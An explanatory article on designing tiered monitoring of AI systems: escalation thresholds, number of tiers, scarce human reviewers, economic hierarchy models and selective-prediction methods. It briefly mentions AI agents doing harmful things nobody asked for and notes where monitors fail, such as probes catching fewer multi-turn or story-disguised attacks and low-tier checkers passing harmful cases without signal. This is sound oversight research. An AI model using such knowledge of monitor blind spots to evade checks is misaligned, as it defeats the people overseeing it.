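# Routing cases in tiered AI monitoring: escalation thresholds, number of tiers and scarce human reviewers

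## What is tiered monitoring, and what must a routing rule decide?

Tiered monitoring is a way to check what AI systems do when they produce far more than anyone could read. An automatic checker that takes little compute screens everything and passes some of it to checkers that take more, and a few items reach people. AI developers use tiered monitoring to catch customers who want help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. They also use it to catch AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) doing something harmful that nobody asked for.

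A *case* is one item to judge: a conversation, a single action by an agent, or a whole agent session. A *tier* is one level of checking. Every case starts at the lowest tier, and *escalation* means passing a case to the next tier instead of deciding it. A *cascade* is a chain of checkers in which each receives only the cases the previous one escalated. The routing rule determines which cases go to which tier.

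### Why not check everything carefully?

There are far too few human reviewers to do all the checking. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). At ordinary reading speed, a person would need about fifty hours to read one million tokens. METR's small team used AI to help read the transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on it. A monitoring system has to handle new traffic every day, whereas this was a single incident.

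Running a strong AI checker on everything is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a checker about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of running that model. Their cheap alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model classifier does. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model, and used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. This cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

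Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found something similar in production. Its earlier safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) increased the computing needed by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. A better classifier, which read both sides of a conversation together, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic therefore put a probe in front of it, so that the classifier read only what the probe had flagged. The finished system increases the computing needed by about 1%, and over a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Part of the improvement comes from giving conversations flagged by the probe a second check instead of refusing them immediately, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms from the probe.

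The usual design follows from this. The lowest tier should miss very little, even if most of what it flags is harmless, and each later tier should be more discriminating than the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this design for monitoring deployed AI systems.

### A running example

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 100 are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. The *base rate*, the share of cases that are harmful, is 0.01%.

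The cheap checker gives each case a score and flags those that score above some level. Its *detection rate*, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 95% (machine-learning papers call this recall). Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1%. One day's work comes out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
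| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. Although the checker's two rates seem good, more than 99% of the cases it flags are harmless.

The cause is the base rate. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate; then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Odds make this easier to see. Before the checker runs, the odds that a case is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 95, but they start so low that they rise only to about 1 to 105. The formula also shows that halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double precision, whereas catching all 100 harmful cases would raise it only slightly, to 0.99%.

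The checker's rates are roughly realistic for easy material, but a 95% catch rate is generous against people who are trying to get past it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for closer study raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and caught about 91% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. It caught only 74% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 58% of those that another AI model had disguised as stories.

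The company employs twenty reviewers, each working eight hours a day at ten minutes a case, so together they can review 960 cases a day. The checker has flagged 10,094. If the reviewers picked 960 of these at random, they would find about nine harmful cases and leave 86 unread. Reviewing every flagged case would take 211 reviewers. To reduce the flagged cases to 960 and still catch all 95 harmful ones, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the present rate.

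Hospitals face the same problem. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) warns against sending cases straight from a mid-grade language model to clinicians, because false alarms quickly overwhelm them. It proposes placing a top-grade model between the two to handle only ambiguous or risky cases.

### Pass, stop or escalate

A tier can pass a case as harmless, stop it, or escalate it. Stopping might mean refusing to answer or blocking an agent's action. The reviewers, at the top, have nobody to escalate to, so they must either pass the case or stop it.

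The choice depends on what mistakes cost. In the example, letting a harmful case through costs $10,000, and wrongly stopping a harmless one costs $50 in customer annoyance or interrupted work. A human review costs $20. Correct decisions cost nothing beyond the checking.

It also depends on how likely the case is to be harmful, and for that the checker's score has to mean something. A *calibrated score* is one that works as a probability: of the cases with a score of 0.1, one in ten is harmful. Suppose that the company has a calibrated score p for a case and no reviewer to send it to. Passing the case costs 10,000p on average, since the loss arises only if the case is harmful. Stopping it costs 50(1 − p). The two are equal when

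p = 50 / 10,050 ≈ 0.005.

The company should pass cases below that probability and stop cases above it. At p = 0.001, passing costs $10 on average and stopping costs about $50. At p = 0.02, passing costs $200 and stopping costs $49. The better choice changes at one chance in 200 because a missed harm costs 200 times as much as a wrongful stop.

If the company knows only that the checker flagged these 10,094 cases, each has a probability of about 0.0094 of being harmful. That is above 0.005, so without reviewers it is cheaper to stop them all than to let them all through. Stopping them all would wrongly stop 9,999 cases, at a cost of about $500,000 a day, while letting them through would cost $950,000. Reviewing them all at $20 each would cost about $202,000 if the reviewers never made mistakes, but the company's reviewers can see only 960 cases.

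Developers who tune their checkers by error rates face the same trade-off. They may weight the false-alarm rate more heavily than the miss rate, even though a single missed harm is far worse than a single false alarm. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, partly because real attacks are so rare. In the running example, the ratio would be fifty to one. Lowering the detection rate by one percentage point lets through one more harmful case a day, a loss of $10,000. Raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds 9,999 wrongful stops a day if the company stops whatever the checker flags, and those cost about $500,000.

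The example assumes that the scores are calibrated, but often they are not. Shah and colleagues note that a classifier will naturally be calibrated if it is trained, with a suitable scoring rule, on the same kind of cases it will later judge, but a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a checker will not. If a score of 0.005 really meant one chance in 2,000, the company would be spending $50 to avoid an expected loss of $5.

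The example also assumes that every harm costs the same and every stop costs the same. A harm worth $1,000,000 would lower the switching point to about 0.00005. If stopping meant shutting down an entire AI system, at a cost of $5,000 when the alarm was false, the switching point would rise to one in three. Shah and colleagues don't calculate a threshold, but they similarly think that even very confident flags should usually lead to an audit, because a shutdown is so costly. Confidence also doesn't settle whether a person should review a case. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) reports that, in a system for checking medical AI, requests for human review often came when the AI agents were highly confident, mostly because the agents had rated the case as high or critical risk.

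### The two design choices

Whoever builds such a system has to choose the thresholds and the number of tiers.

An *escalation threshold* is a score at which a tier switches between deciding cases itself and escalating them to the next tier. A tier that can allow, stop or escalate a case needs two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues' probe allows everything below the lower threshold, stops everything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to the language model. Anthropic's production system has a single threshold at its lowest tier, because the probe escalates whatever it flags and stops nothing itself. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe the same arrangement as a filter that uses little compute to clear inputs that are almost certainly safe and leaves the rest to a stronger model.

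The system in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead ranks all cases by score and escalates a fixed percentage on either side of the median, because its probe's scores were imperfectly calibrated. That makes sense where harmful and harmless cases are about equally common. It would work badly in the running example, where 9,999 of every 10,000 cases are harmless. The cases around the median would be ordinary harmless ones, and reviewers would spend their day on them without seeing the 95 near the top of the ranking. A rule for escalating uncertain cases therefore needs a measure of uncertainty that takes account of the base rate and the costs.

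The thresholds must also fit the reviewers' capacity. Lowering the escalation threshold can catch more harm, but once escalations exceed the 960 cases a day that reviewers can handle, it only lengthens the queue, and the routing rule must cover the overflow. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for the continuous evaluation of AI systems, addresses a similar shortage at the level of the organisation, which may be unable to afford all the monitoring it has planned. Under the framework, the organisation funds planned checks in a fixed order of priority and lists the unfunded ones for a governance committee, so that nobody can quietly reclassify them as less important. According to *R-BED*, whether this order prevents more harm than another is untested. Whatever the order, it seems worth keeping a similar list of flagged cases that nobody has read, because they are easily mistaken for cleared ones.

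The number of tiers varies in practice. Anthropic's safeguard has two automatic stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which covers monitoring of the company's internal AI use, lists four automated layers before the human response: probes, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. An extra tier between the cheap checker and the human reviewers can remove false alarms for less than human review costs, but it still takes time and money. No later tier can recover the five harmful cases that the cheap checker missed, and each added tier may drop some of the 95 it caught.

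Three bodies of theory bear on these choices. The first is the economic theory of problem-solving hierarchies, above all Luis Garicano's model, in which workers handle common problems and pass rarer ones to a few experts whose time is expensive. The second is selective prediction, which studies classifiers that can abstain when their confidence is low and derives thresholds from the losses assigned to errors and to abstentions. The third is learning to defer, which trains a system to hand over the cases that a particular expert would decide better, which may not be the cases that are hardest for the system.

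## How do economists explain who handles which problem?

The standard economic account comes from Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), which models a firm whose workers face problems they may not know how to solve. If the firm taught every worker to solve every problem, it would pay for a lot of knowledge that hardly anyone uses. If it sent every problem to an expert, the experts would spend their time on trivial ones. Most firms do something in between, and Garicano showed how the best arrangement depends on the cost of learning and the cost of asking for help.

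### The model

Each worker spends her time producing, and each unit of production time brings one problem. The firm gets one unit of output if somebody solves the problem and nothing otherwise. It knows how common each kind of problem is but can't tell which kind will come next. The kinds lie along a line, with the most common at zero and rarer ones further along, and z is a position on that line.

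Learning costs c per unit of length, so learning to solve everything from zero to z costs cz. When a worker meets a problem she can't solve, she can ask a helper, which takes h units of the helper's time, where h is less than one. This is the *communication cost*. The helper spends this time even when she doesn't know the answer, because she has to hear the problem before she can tell. Reviewers of AI systems are in much the same position, since a case takes ten minutes of their time whether or not it is harmful.

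Helpers have only so much time. If workers pass up a share q of their problems, each worker uses hq of a helper's time, so one helper can serve

1 / (hq)

workers. This number is the *span of control*. In the running example, h is 1/48 of an eight-hour day and q is about 1%, so one reviewer can cover about 4,755 of the company's cases a day.

The firm decides what each group learns, whom the group asks for help and how many people are in it. The firm chooses these to maximize output per person after paying for learning.

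All this assumes that nobody can tell from looking at a problem who will know the answer. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, contrast this with a household electrical fault. The householder knows the problem is electrical and calls an electrician, so electricians and plumbers can work at the same level. A hierarchy is useful when problems are hard to match to experts, because the easiest way to find out whether a problem needs an expert is then to let somebody less expert try it.

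*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys other economic explanations of hierarchy that start from the limits of human thinking. In one group of models, a hierarchy saves time because its members process information in parallel. An older approach, team theory, has its own version of "management by exception", the practice of referring only unusual matters upwards. Each member of a team normally acts on what they have seen, but if anyone sees something abnormal, the whole team holds an emergency conference, which has a fixed cost. The team must decide in advance which observations are abnormal enough to justify a conference, which is close to choosing an escalation threshold. However, Garicano and Prat point out that team theory has no way to determine what different ways of sharing information would cost. Garicano's model includes that cost in the form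 of helpers' time.

### Four features of the best organisation

In the best arrangement in Garicano's model, people specialise, with some only producing and others only helping. Learning something costs the same however often it is used, so the firm gains from keeping each piece of knowledge in constant use. Someone who did both jobs would have to learn what each requires, and half of that knowledge would always be idle. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a review of the literature that grew out of the model, describes the benefit of specialising as a higher utilisation rate of knowledge.

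The layers also learn different things. A helper only hears about problems that the workers below her couldn't solve, so she would never use knowledge of how to solve the ones they can. This result is less realistic than the others, because people often have to understand ordinary problems before they can make sense of unusual ones.

Workers at the bottom learn the most common problems, and each layer above learns rarer ones. Garicano argues for this by considering what happens when two layers swap knowledge. Suppose one kind of problem makes up 30% of the total and another, equally costly to learn, makes up 5%. If the workers know the rare kind and the helpers know the common kind, 30 problems in every 100 are passed up to the helpers. With h at 0.2, answering them takes 6 units of the helpers' time. If the two groups swap knowledge, the cost of learning stays the same and the firm can solve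 the same problems, but only 5 in every 100 are passed up, which takes 1 unit of the helpers' time. The firm then needs fewer helpers and can move the rest to production. A swap like this improves any organisation in which a lower layer knows something rarer than a higher layer does, so the best organisation can't have this arrangement.

Finally, the organisation is a pyramid. Each layer receives only the problems the layer below couldn't solve, and answering a question takes less time than the production that gave rise to it, so each layer needs fewer people than the one below.

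### A worked case

To get numerical results from the model, Garicano assumed that problems become exponentially rarer along the line, so the share of problems beyond position z is e^(−λz). A high λ means that most problems are of a few common kinds, so λ measures how predictable the work is. The exponential distribution is also convenient because the distribution of problems left over after each layer has the same shape as the original, so every layer of helpers faces the same kind of decision.

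If the firm can add as many layers as it likes, the best span of control is the same at every level:

s = λ/c − ln h.

Workers at the bottom escalate a share 1/(hs) of their problems, and each layer above passes on a share 1/s of what it receives.

With λ = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the span is 10 + 1.61, or about 11.6. Of every 100 problems, the workers solve 57 and pass 43 up. The first layer of helpers solves all but about 4 of these, and the second layer leaves about one in 300 of the original problems unsolved. Out of 1,000 people, about 914 produce, 79 work in the first layer of helpers and 7 in the second, with a fraction of a person above them.

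The hierarchy's net output is about 0.82 per person, compared with 0.67 for a worker with nobody to ask. That worker would do best to learn to solve 90% of problems, at a learning cost of 0.23. Before learning costs, the hierarchy produces only slightly more (0.91 per person against 0.90), so nearly all its advantage comes from its lower learning cost, about 0.10 per person.

The 43% is far higher than the 1% that the cheap checker escalates in the running example. But these values of c and h are only illustrative, and how the escalated share changes with them matters more.

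### Cheaper help and cheaper learning

Suppose that the firm finds a way to halve one of its two costs. The formulas give the following results:

| | Span of control | Share escalated from the bottom | Cost of one escalation | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, h = 0.2 | 11.6 | 43% | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Halve h to 0.1 | 12.3 | 81% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Halve c to 0.05 | 21.6 | 23% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

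Making it easier to ask for help and making it easier to learn are worth nearly the same to the firm. But workers escalate almost twice as much when asking becomes easier, and about half as much when learning does.

The reason is in the decision that a worker faces at the edge of what she knows. If she learns slightly more, she pays c for each extra unit of length. In return, she avoids escalating some problems. With an exponential distribution, the problems just beyond her knowledge occur at a rate of λ times the share she now escalates. She should keep learning until the two balance, at which point

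share escalated × cost of one escalation = c/λ.

The cost of one escalation includes the value of the helpers' time, their learning, and the chance that the problem has to go further up. In the first row of the table it is 0.23 units of output, about three-quarters of which is the helpers' time. Halving h nearly halves this cost but leaves c/λ at 0.1, so the share must nearly double. Halving c halves c/λ but lowers the cost of an escalation only slightly, because the helpers' time is as valuable as before, so the share must fall by almost half.

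Halving h only reduces the number of first-layer helpers from about 8.6 to 8.1 for every 100 workers, because they answer each question in half the time but answer nearly twice as many. If h fell to about 0.08, the workers would learn nothing and send everything up. Halving c instead reduces the number of helpers to 4.6 for every 100 workers. Making the work twice as predictable has the same effect on all these figures, because λ and c affect them only through the ratio λ/c.

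A monitoring company could likewise spend on tools that let a reviewer judge a case in five minutes instead of ten, or on a better cheap checker. On Garicano's reasoning, if reviewers become faster, the company should adjust its escalation threshold to send them more cases, rather than leave it unchanged and accept a shorter queue. If the checker improves, the company should send reviewers fewer cases. The two improvements call for opposite changes in routing, a difference developers often obscure by describing both as making oversight more efficient.

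The two directions do not depend on the exponential distribution. Bloom and colleagues derived them in a simpler model with only two layers, in which managers know everything their workers know and the firm has to solve every problem. They needed to assume only that problems become steadily rarer along the line. In that model, easier communication could raise or lower the span of control, because workers ask more questions but each question takes less time. In the exponential case the two effects almost cancel out, so the span rises only from 11.6 to 12.3.

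### Evidence from firms

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with two jobs. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because a message home took too long. Now that messages travel quickly, ministers in the capital make the decisions and ambassadors speak for them. Nurses, meanwhile, can diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because medical information has become easier to get. If these jobs are typical, technology that spreads information should move decisions down a hierarchy, while technology that speeds up communication should move them up.

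To test this, the researchers combined two sets of data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The first came from a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. The interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without permission from head office, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked how far production workers controlled the pace of work and the division of tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

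The second set recorded which software and networks each firm used. Bloom and colleagues treated two kinds of software as making information easier to get: enterprise resource planning (ERP), which puts a company's data on orders, stock, staff and finance in one system, and computer-aided design and manufacturing software, which helps production workers solve technical problems. They treated intranets, the private networks that connect a firm's sites, as making communication easier. Each technology affects both access to information and communication, but the test requires only that it affect one more than the other.

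In a regression that included both technologies, ERP was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers, and intranets with about 0.19 less. The standard errors were about 0.09 and 0.10, so both estimates are only about two standard errors from zero. Bloom and colleagues calculated that if the share of firms using ERP rose by 20 percentage points from its average of 34%, managers' autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly what one would expect from a 38% increase in the proportion of graduates in the workforce.

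Results on the factory floor were more mixed. As the theory predicts, workers with design and manufacturing software had more control over their work, and their managers supervised more people. Workers in firms with intranets seemed to have less control, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Intranets also had no clear relation to the number of people a manager supervised, a relation on which the theory makes no firm prediction.

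The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the study because the main rival theories don't predict them. Both ERP and intranets should have given local managers more freedom if they mattered mainly because they helped units coordinate, and less if they mattered mainly because they let head office monitor those managers. Automating routine tasks should have reduced what workers do. Bloom and colleagues also controlled for managers' bonuses, in case incentives were the true explanation, and the two estimates barely changed.

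The technology may not have caused the difference, because firms that already give their managers more freedom might also be more inclined to buy ERP. The researchers therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to adopt ERP, and distance did not predict their size, workforce education or use of intranets. For intranets, the researchers used differences in telecommunications prices between countries, combined with how heavily each industry relies on such networks. Both methods gave effects in the expected directions, and these were much larger than in the simple comparisons. I would put little weight on the sizes, though, because distance and prices predicted adoption less strongly than the researchers would have liked, and when they used both methods together, only the result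 for ERP approached statistical significance.

The study measured who took decisions but did not count how many questions went up, so it supports the direction of the effects Garicano's model predicts but does not test his formulas. Other work broadly fits the model. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that in American law firms, more knowledgeable lawyers work under more knowledgeable partners, who also lead larger teams. In French firms that grow, pay at each level changes very differently depending on whether the firm adds a layer of management, which suggests that adding a layer changes what the people below it need to know.

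### Adding AI to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a hierarchy of this kind. People differ in knowledge, measured by the share z of problems they can solve alone. A firm has at most two layers, with workers who attempt problems and a solver who helps with those they can't solve. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and each can replace an equally knowledgeable person in either job. They assume that computing power is plentiful relative to human time, so human time limits how much people and AI can do together.

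One solver can serve 1/(h(1 − z)) workers, which is the earlier span formula with 1 − z as the share escalated. In Ide and Talamàs's examples, h is one half. A human solver can then serve about 3.5 AI workers if AI can solve 42.5% of problems, and about 13 if it can solve 85%. A person able to solve 90% of problems would produce 0.9 units working alone. If she served the weaker AI workers instead, she would earn about 1.65 after paying for the computing power.

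The effect on everyone else depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as people who were workers before it arrived, it makes routine work cheap. Firms then want more solvers, and some of the better workers become solvers. If it knows as much as people who used to be solvers, it makes expert help cheap, and some of the weaker solvers go back to routine work. If AI may only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, because they get cheap help without having to compete with AI for their own jobs, but total output is lower because some computing power goes unused.

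A firm in this model never uses the same AI in both layers, because an AI solver could solve only the problems that the AI worker had already solved. Ide and Talamàs also find that when several available AI systems need similar amounts of computing power, firms use only the best one. Firms use a weaker system only if it needs much less computing power, which is also the reason to put a probe in front of a language model.

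Ide and Talamàs mostly analyze an economy with more work than people and AI can do together. Monitoring is closer to a case they treat as an extension, in which there is enough computing power for AI to attempt every problem. In a 2024 draft, they explain that AI then tries every problem first, and people with more knowledge than the AI work only on the problems it can't solve. The resulting hierarchy has a machine at the bottom and human specialists above it, much like the one AI developers have built for monitoring.

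With two layers, a problem can go up only once. So when AI can only advise, someone who knows slightly less than the AI would rather ask a person, even if the AI is free, because the AI could solve very few of the problems she can't. If problems could go up several times and asking were free, she would always try the AI first. An intermediate AI tier is therefore much more attractive when cases it can't settle can still go to a person.

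Ide and Talamàs don't test these results, but they mention two studies as anecdotal evidence. In a 2022 survey of lawyers working on mergers, junior lawyers had moved on to more complex work as AI took over document review. In a study of investment banks, junior analysts had become more distant from senior partners.

### When human checking is the scarce input

In Ide and Talamàs's model, experts are valuable because they can solve problems that AI can't. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to become able to do almost any work whose results someone can measure, including the work of experts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) They argue that people will still be scarce because someone must spend time checking whether AI did the right thing and take responsibility if it didn't.

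Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls slowly, they argue, because people can read and think only so fast and may have to wait a long time to learn how a decision turned out. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They call this range of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". A company has good reason to use unchecked AI for these tasks, because it keeps the profits while other people bear much of the risk.

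They think this also explains which AI products caught on first. Users can check chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds, but the output of an agent that works for days on a complicated task is far harder to judge.

Suppose that traffic in the running example grows tenfold, to 10,000,000 cases a day, while the base rate and the number of reviewers stay the same. There would then be 1,000 harmful cases a day, but the reviewers could see only 960 cases. Even if the automatic tiers escalated every harmful case and nothing else, 40 of them a day would never reach a person. The company would have to hire more reviewers or let machines make some of the final decisions.

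How serious this becomes depends on whether the cost of verification falls as slowly as Catalini and colleagues assume. AI can do some of the reading, as it did for METR's investigators, and in Garicano's terms this lowers h if it lets a reviewer reach a sound judgement sooner. Catalini and colleagues distrust having AI take over the verification itself, because the AI that checks may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. When the two agree for that reason, people become more confident in the work even though the agreement is little evidence that it is correct.

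Catalini and colleagues also see a threat to the supply of experts. People become good at judging difficult work partly by doing a lot of easy work first, and AI is taking over the easy work. In Garicano's model, by contrast, helpers can learn to solve rare problems without ever having handled common ones. If reviewers need practice on ordinary cases, a routing rule that sends them only exceptions will save their time today but may leave fewer competent reviewers later. Catalini and colleagues add that experts can speed up their own replacement by recording what they know, since those records become training data for the systems that replace them. Reviewers' decisions on escalated cases are an obvious source of such data for a cheap checker.

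Blind spots are a difficulty for Garicano's model too. Its workers always know when they can't solve a problem, and they escalate it. But a lower-tier AI checker can give a harmful case a low score and let it through, with no sign that the case should have been escalated.

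## When should a checker that can be wrong pass a case up?

A checker may make mistakes without warning, so a routing rule has to start from the chance that the checker's decision is wrong. Selective prediction takes this approach, and its basic rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an item instead of classifying it.

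### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when its best decision has a higher expected cost than abstaining. In the running example, abstaining means sending the case to a reviewer. The *review price*, r, is the full cost of one human review, here $20. For now, we assume that reviewers are always right and that r doesn't depend on how many cases are waiting.

Without a reviewer, a case with probability p of being harmful costs the company either 10,000p or 50(1 − p) on average, whichever is less. A review is therefore worth its price when

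min(10,000p, 50(1 − p)) > r.

Passing a case costs more than $20 when p is above 0.002, and stopping it costs more than $20 when p is below 0.6. The company should pass cases with p below 0.002, stop those with p above 0.6, and escalate the rest.

| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of stopping | Gain from a $20 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $5 | $49.98 | −$15 |
| 0.002 | $20 | $49.90 | $0 |
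| 0.005 | $50 | $49.75 | $29.75 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $45 | $25 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $25 | $5 |
| 0.6 | $6,000 | $20 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $9,000 | $5 | −$15 |

A review is never worth more than about $50 here, however bad the harm, because the company can always stop the case instead. If a missed harm cost $1,000,000, the lower threshold would fall to 0.00002, but the upper threshold would stay at 0.6 and the most valuable review would still be worth about $50. The cost of stopping matters much more. If a false alarm shut down a whole AI system at a cost of $5,000, a review could be worth up to $3,333 and the band would extend to 0.996, so almost every alarm would go to a person.

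The table also shows that reviewers are most useful for cases that are about 99.5% likely to be harmless, so "escalate whatever the checker is unsure about" is a poor summary of the rule. Reviewing a case with an even chance of being harmful, the most uncertain kind, gains only $5. The textbook version of the rule, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), gives both kinds of error the same cost, which centres the band on one half. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

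The same paper points out that a classifier needs accurate probabilities only near the thresholds. The company would stop a case whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.99. But it needs to tell 0.001 from 0.004, and few checkers can do that reliably.

Chow also worked out how much abstaining reduces errors. If a classifier abstains whenever its chance of error is above a threshold t, lowering t slightly makes it abstain on a few more cases, each with a chance of error of almost exactly t. A hundred extra abstentions remove about forty errors when t is 0.4 but only about five when t is 0.05, so the first abstentions are the most useful. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the classifier abstains at each threshold, without labeling any cases.

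All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that if they contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A second approach measures how often the checker is wrong instead of relying on correct probabilities. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two numbers to describe a classifier that may abstain: *coverage*, the share of cases it decides, and *risk*, its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold for deciding usually lowers both, and the *risk-coverage curve* plots one against the other.

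A developer can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). A company with a fixed number of reviewers is closer to the second. Its reviewers can read 960 cases out of 1,000,000, so the automatic tiers must decide the other 99.904%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what share of cases a classifier can decide if it must never be wrong. They assumed that at least one of the candidate rules is perfect. Their classifier keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and abstains on a case whenever two of those rules disagree. With a finite number of candidates, the share of cases it leaves undecided is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples. With infinitely many, there may be no useful guarantee. Even for simple linear classifiers, they found a distribution of cases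 on which the classifier must abstain every time to guarantee zero errors. A developer who insists on almost no automatic mistakes may therefore end up escalating almost every case.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a practical method for setting a confidence threshold on a trained classifier. The developer chooses a maximum error rate and sets aside labelled cases that the classifier has not seen. The method sorts these by the classifier's confidence and tries a series of thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases kept and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then chooses the threshold that keeps the most cases while that upper limit stays below the maximum.

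The upper limit matters because a classifier can look good on a small sample by luck. Five errors in 1,000 cases is an error rate of 0.5%, but a classifier with a true rate of about 1.6% would make five or fewer errors one time in a thousand. The method also accounts for testing several thresholds, since each extra test raises the chance of a lucky result.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to classify all of them. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the guarantee would fail. The classifier then classified 78.6% of the test images, declined the rest, and was wrong on 0.92% of those it classified. When they allowed an error rate of 5%, it classified 96%.

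The method needs only a score that ranks cases well by how likely the checker is to be right. If cases scored 0.9 are really right only 70% of the time, the threshold ends up at a different score. Geifman and El-Yaniv also preferred to set an error rate because the consequences can be hard to quantify, as when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. A monitoring company still can't entirely avoid judging those consequences, because choosing a 1% limit instead of a 2% limit implies some view of how bad errors are.

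### Cheap judges with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this method to a cascade of language models that predicted which of two summaries of a text, or two answers to a question, people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, judged first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was too low as well, the system gave no verdict.

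The researchers first needed a better measure of confidence, because the probability the model assigns to its verdict and the confidence it gives when prompted were both much too high. They gave the model a few examples of one person's past choices and had it predict that person's verdict, doing this for up to five people. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives low confidence when the simulated people disagree. On one set of chat answers, this cut *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.217 to 0.095 for GPT-4 and from 0.374 to 0.075 for Mistral.

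Jung and colleagues then set the thresholds using about 500 cases that people had labelled. For each model, they started with a very strict threshold and relaxed it step by step, stopping before the plausible rate of disagreement with people rose above the limit. They calibrated each model only on the cases that earlier models had left undecided. In any cascade, the cases that reach a later tier are harder than average, so a threshold chosen on ordinary cases would be too lenient there.

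The resulting guarantee depends on two numbers the user chooses, such as 90% agreement with the human majority and a 10% chance that the calibration sample was misleading. With those choices, there is at least a 90% probability that the system will agree with the human majority on at least 90% of the cases it decides. The guarantee covers the average over those cases, so it gives no assurance about any particular one.

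| Task | Target agreement | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Each row averages 1,000 random splits of the data, and the system met its targets about as often as the theory guarantees. At a target of 80%, the system decided 79.1% of the chat cases, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those decided cases. When GPT-4 judged every case alone, it almost never reached the 80% target.

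Simpler methods did much worse. When the researchers took GPT-4's confidence at face value and kept every summary verdict above 0.9, only 42% of runs reached 90% agreement. When they chose the threshold from the observed error rate, without allowing for chance, 47.5% of runs reached it.

Better confidence estimates also take more computing power. At the 85% target, the cascade with five simulated people cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one simulated person, it cost about two-thirds as much as GPT-4, and its coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. For monitoring, the cheaper version seems like the better choice.

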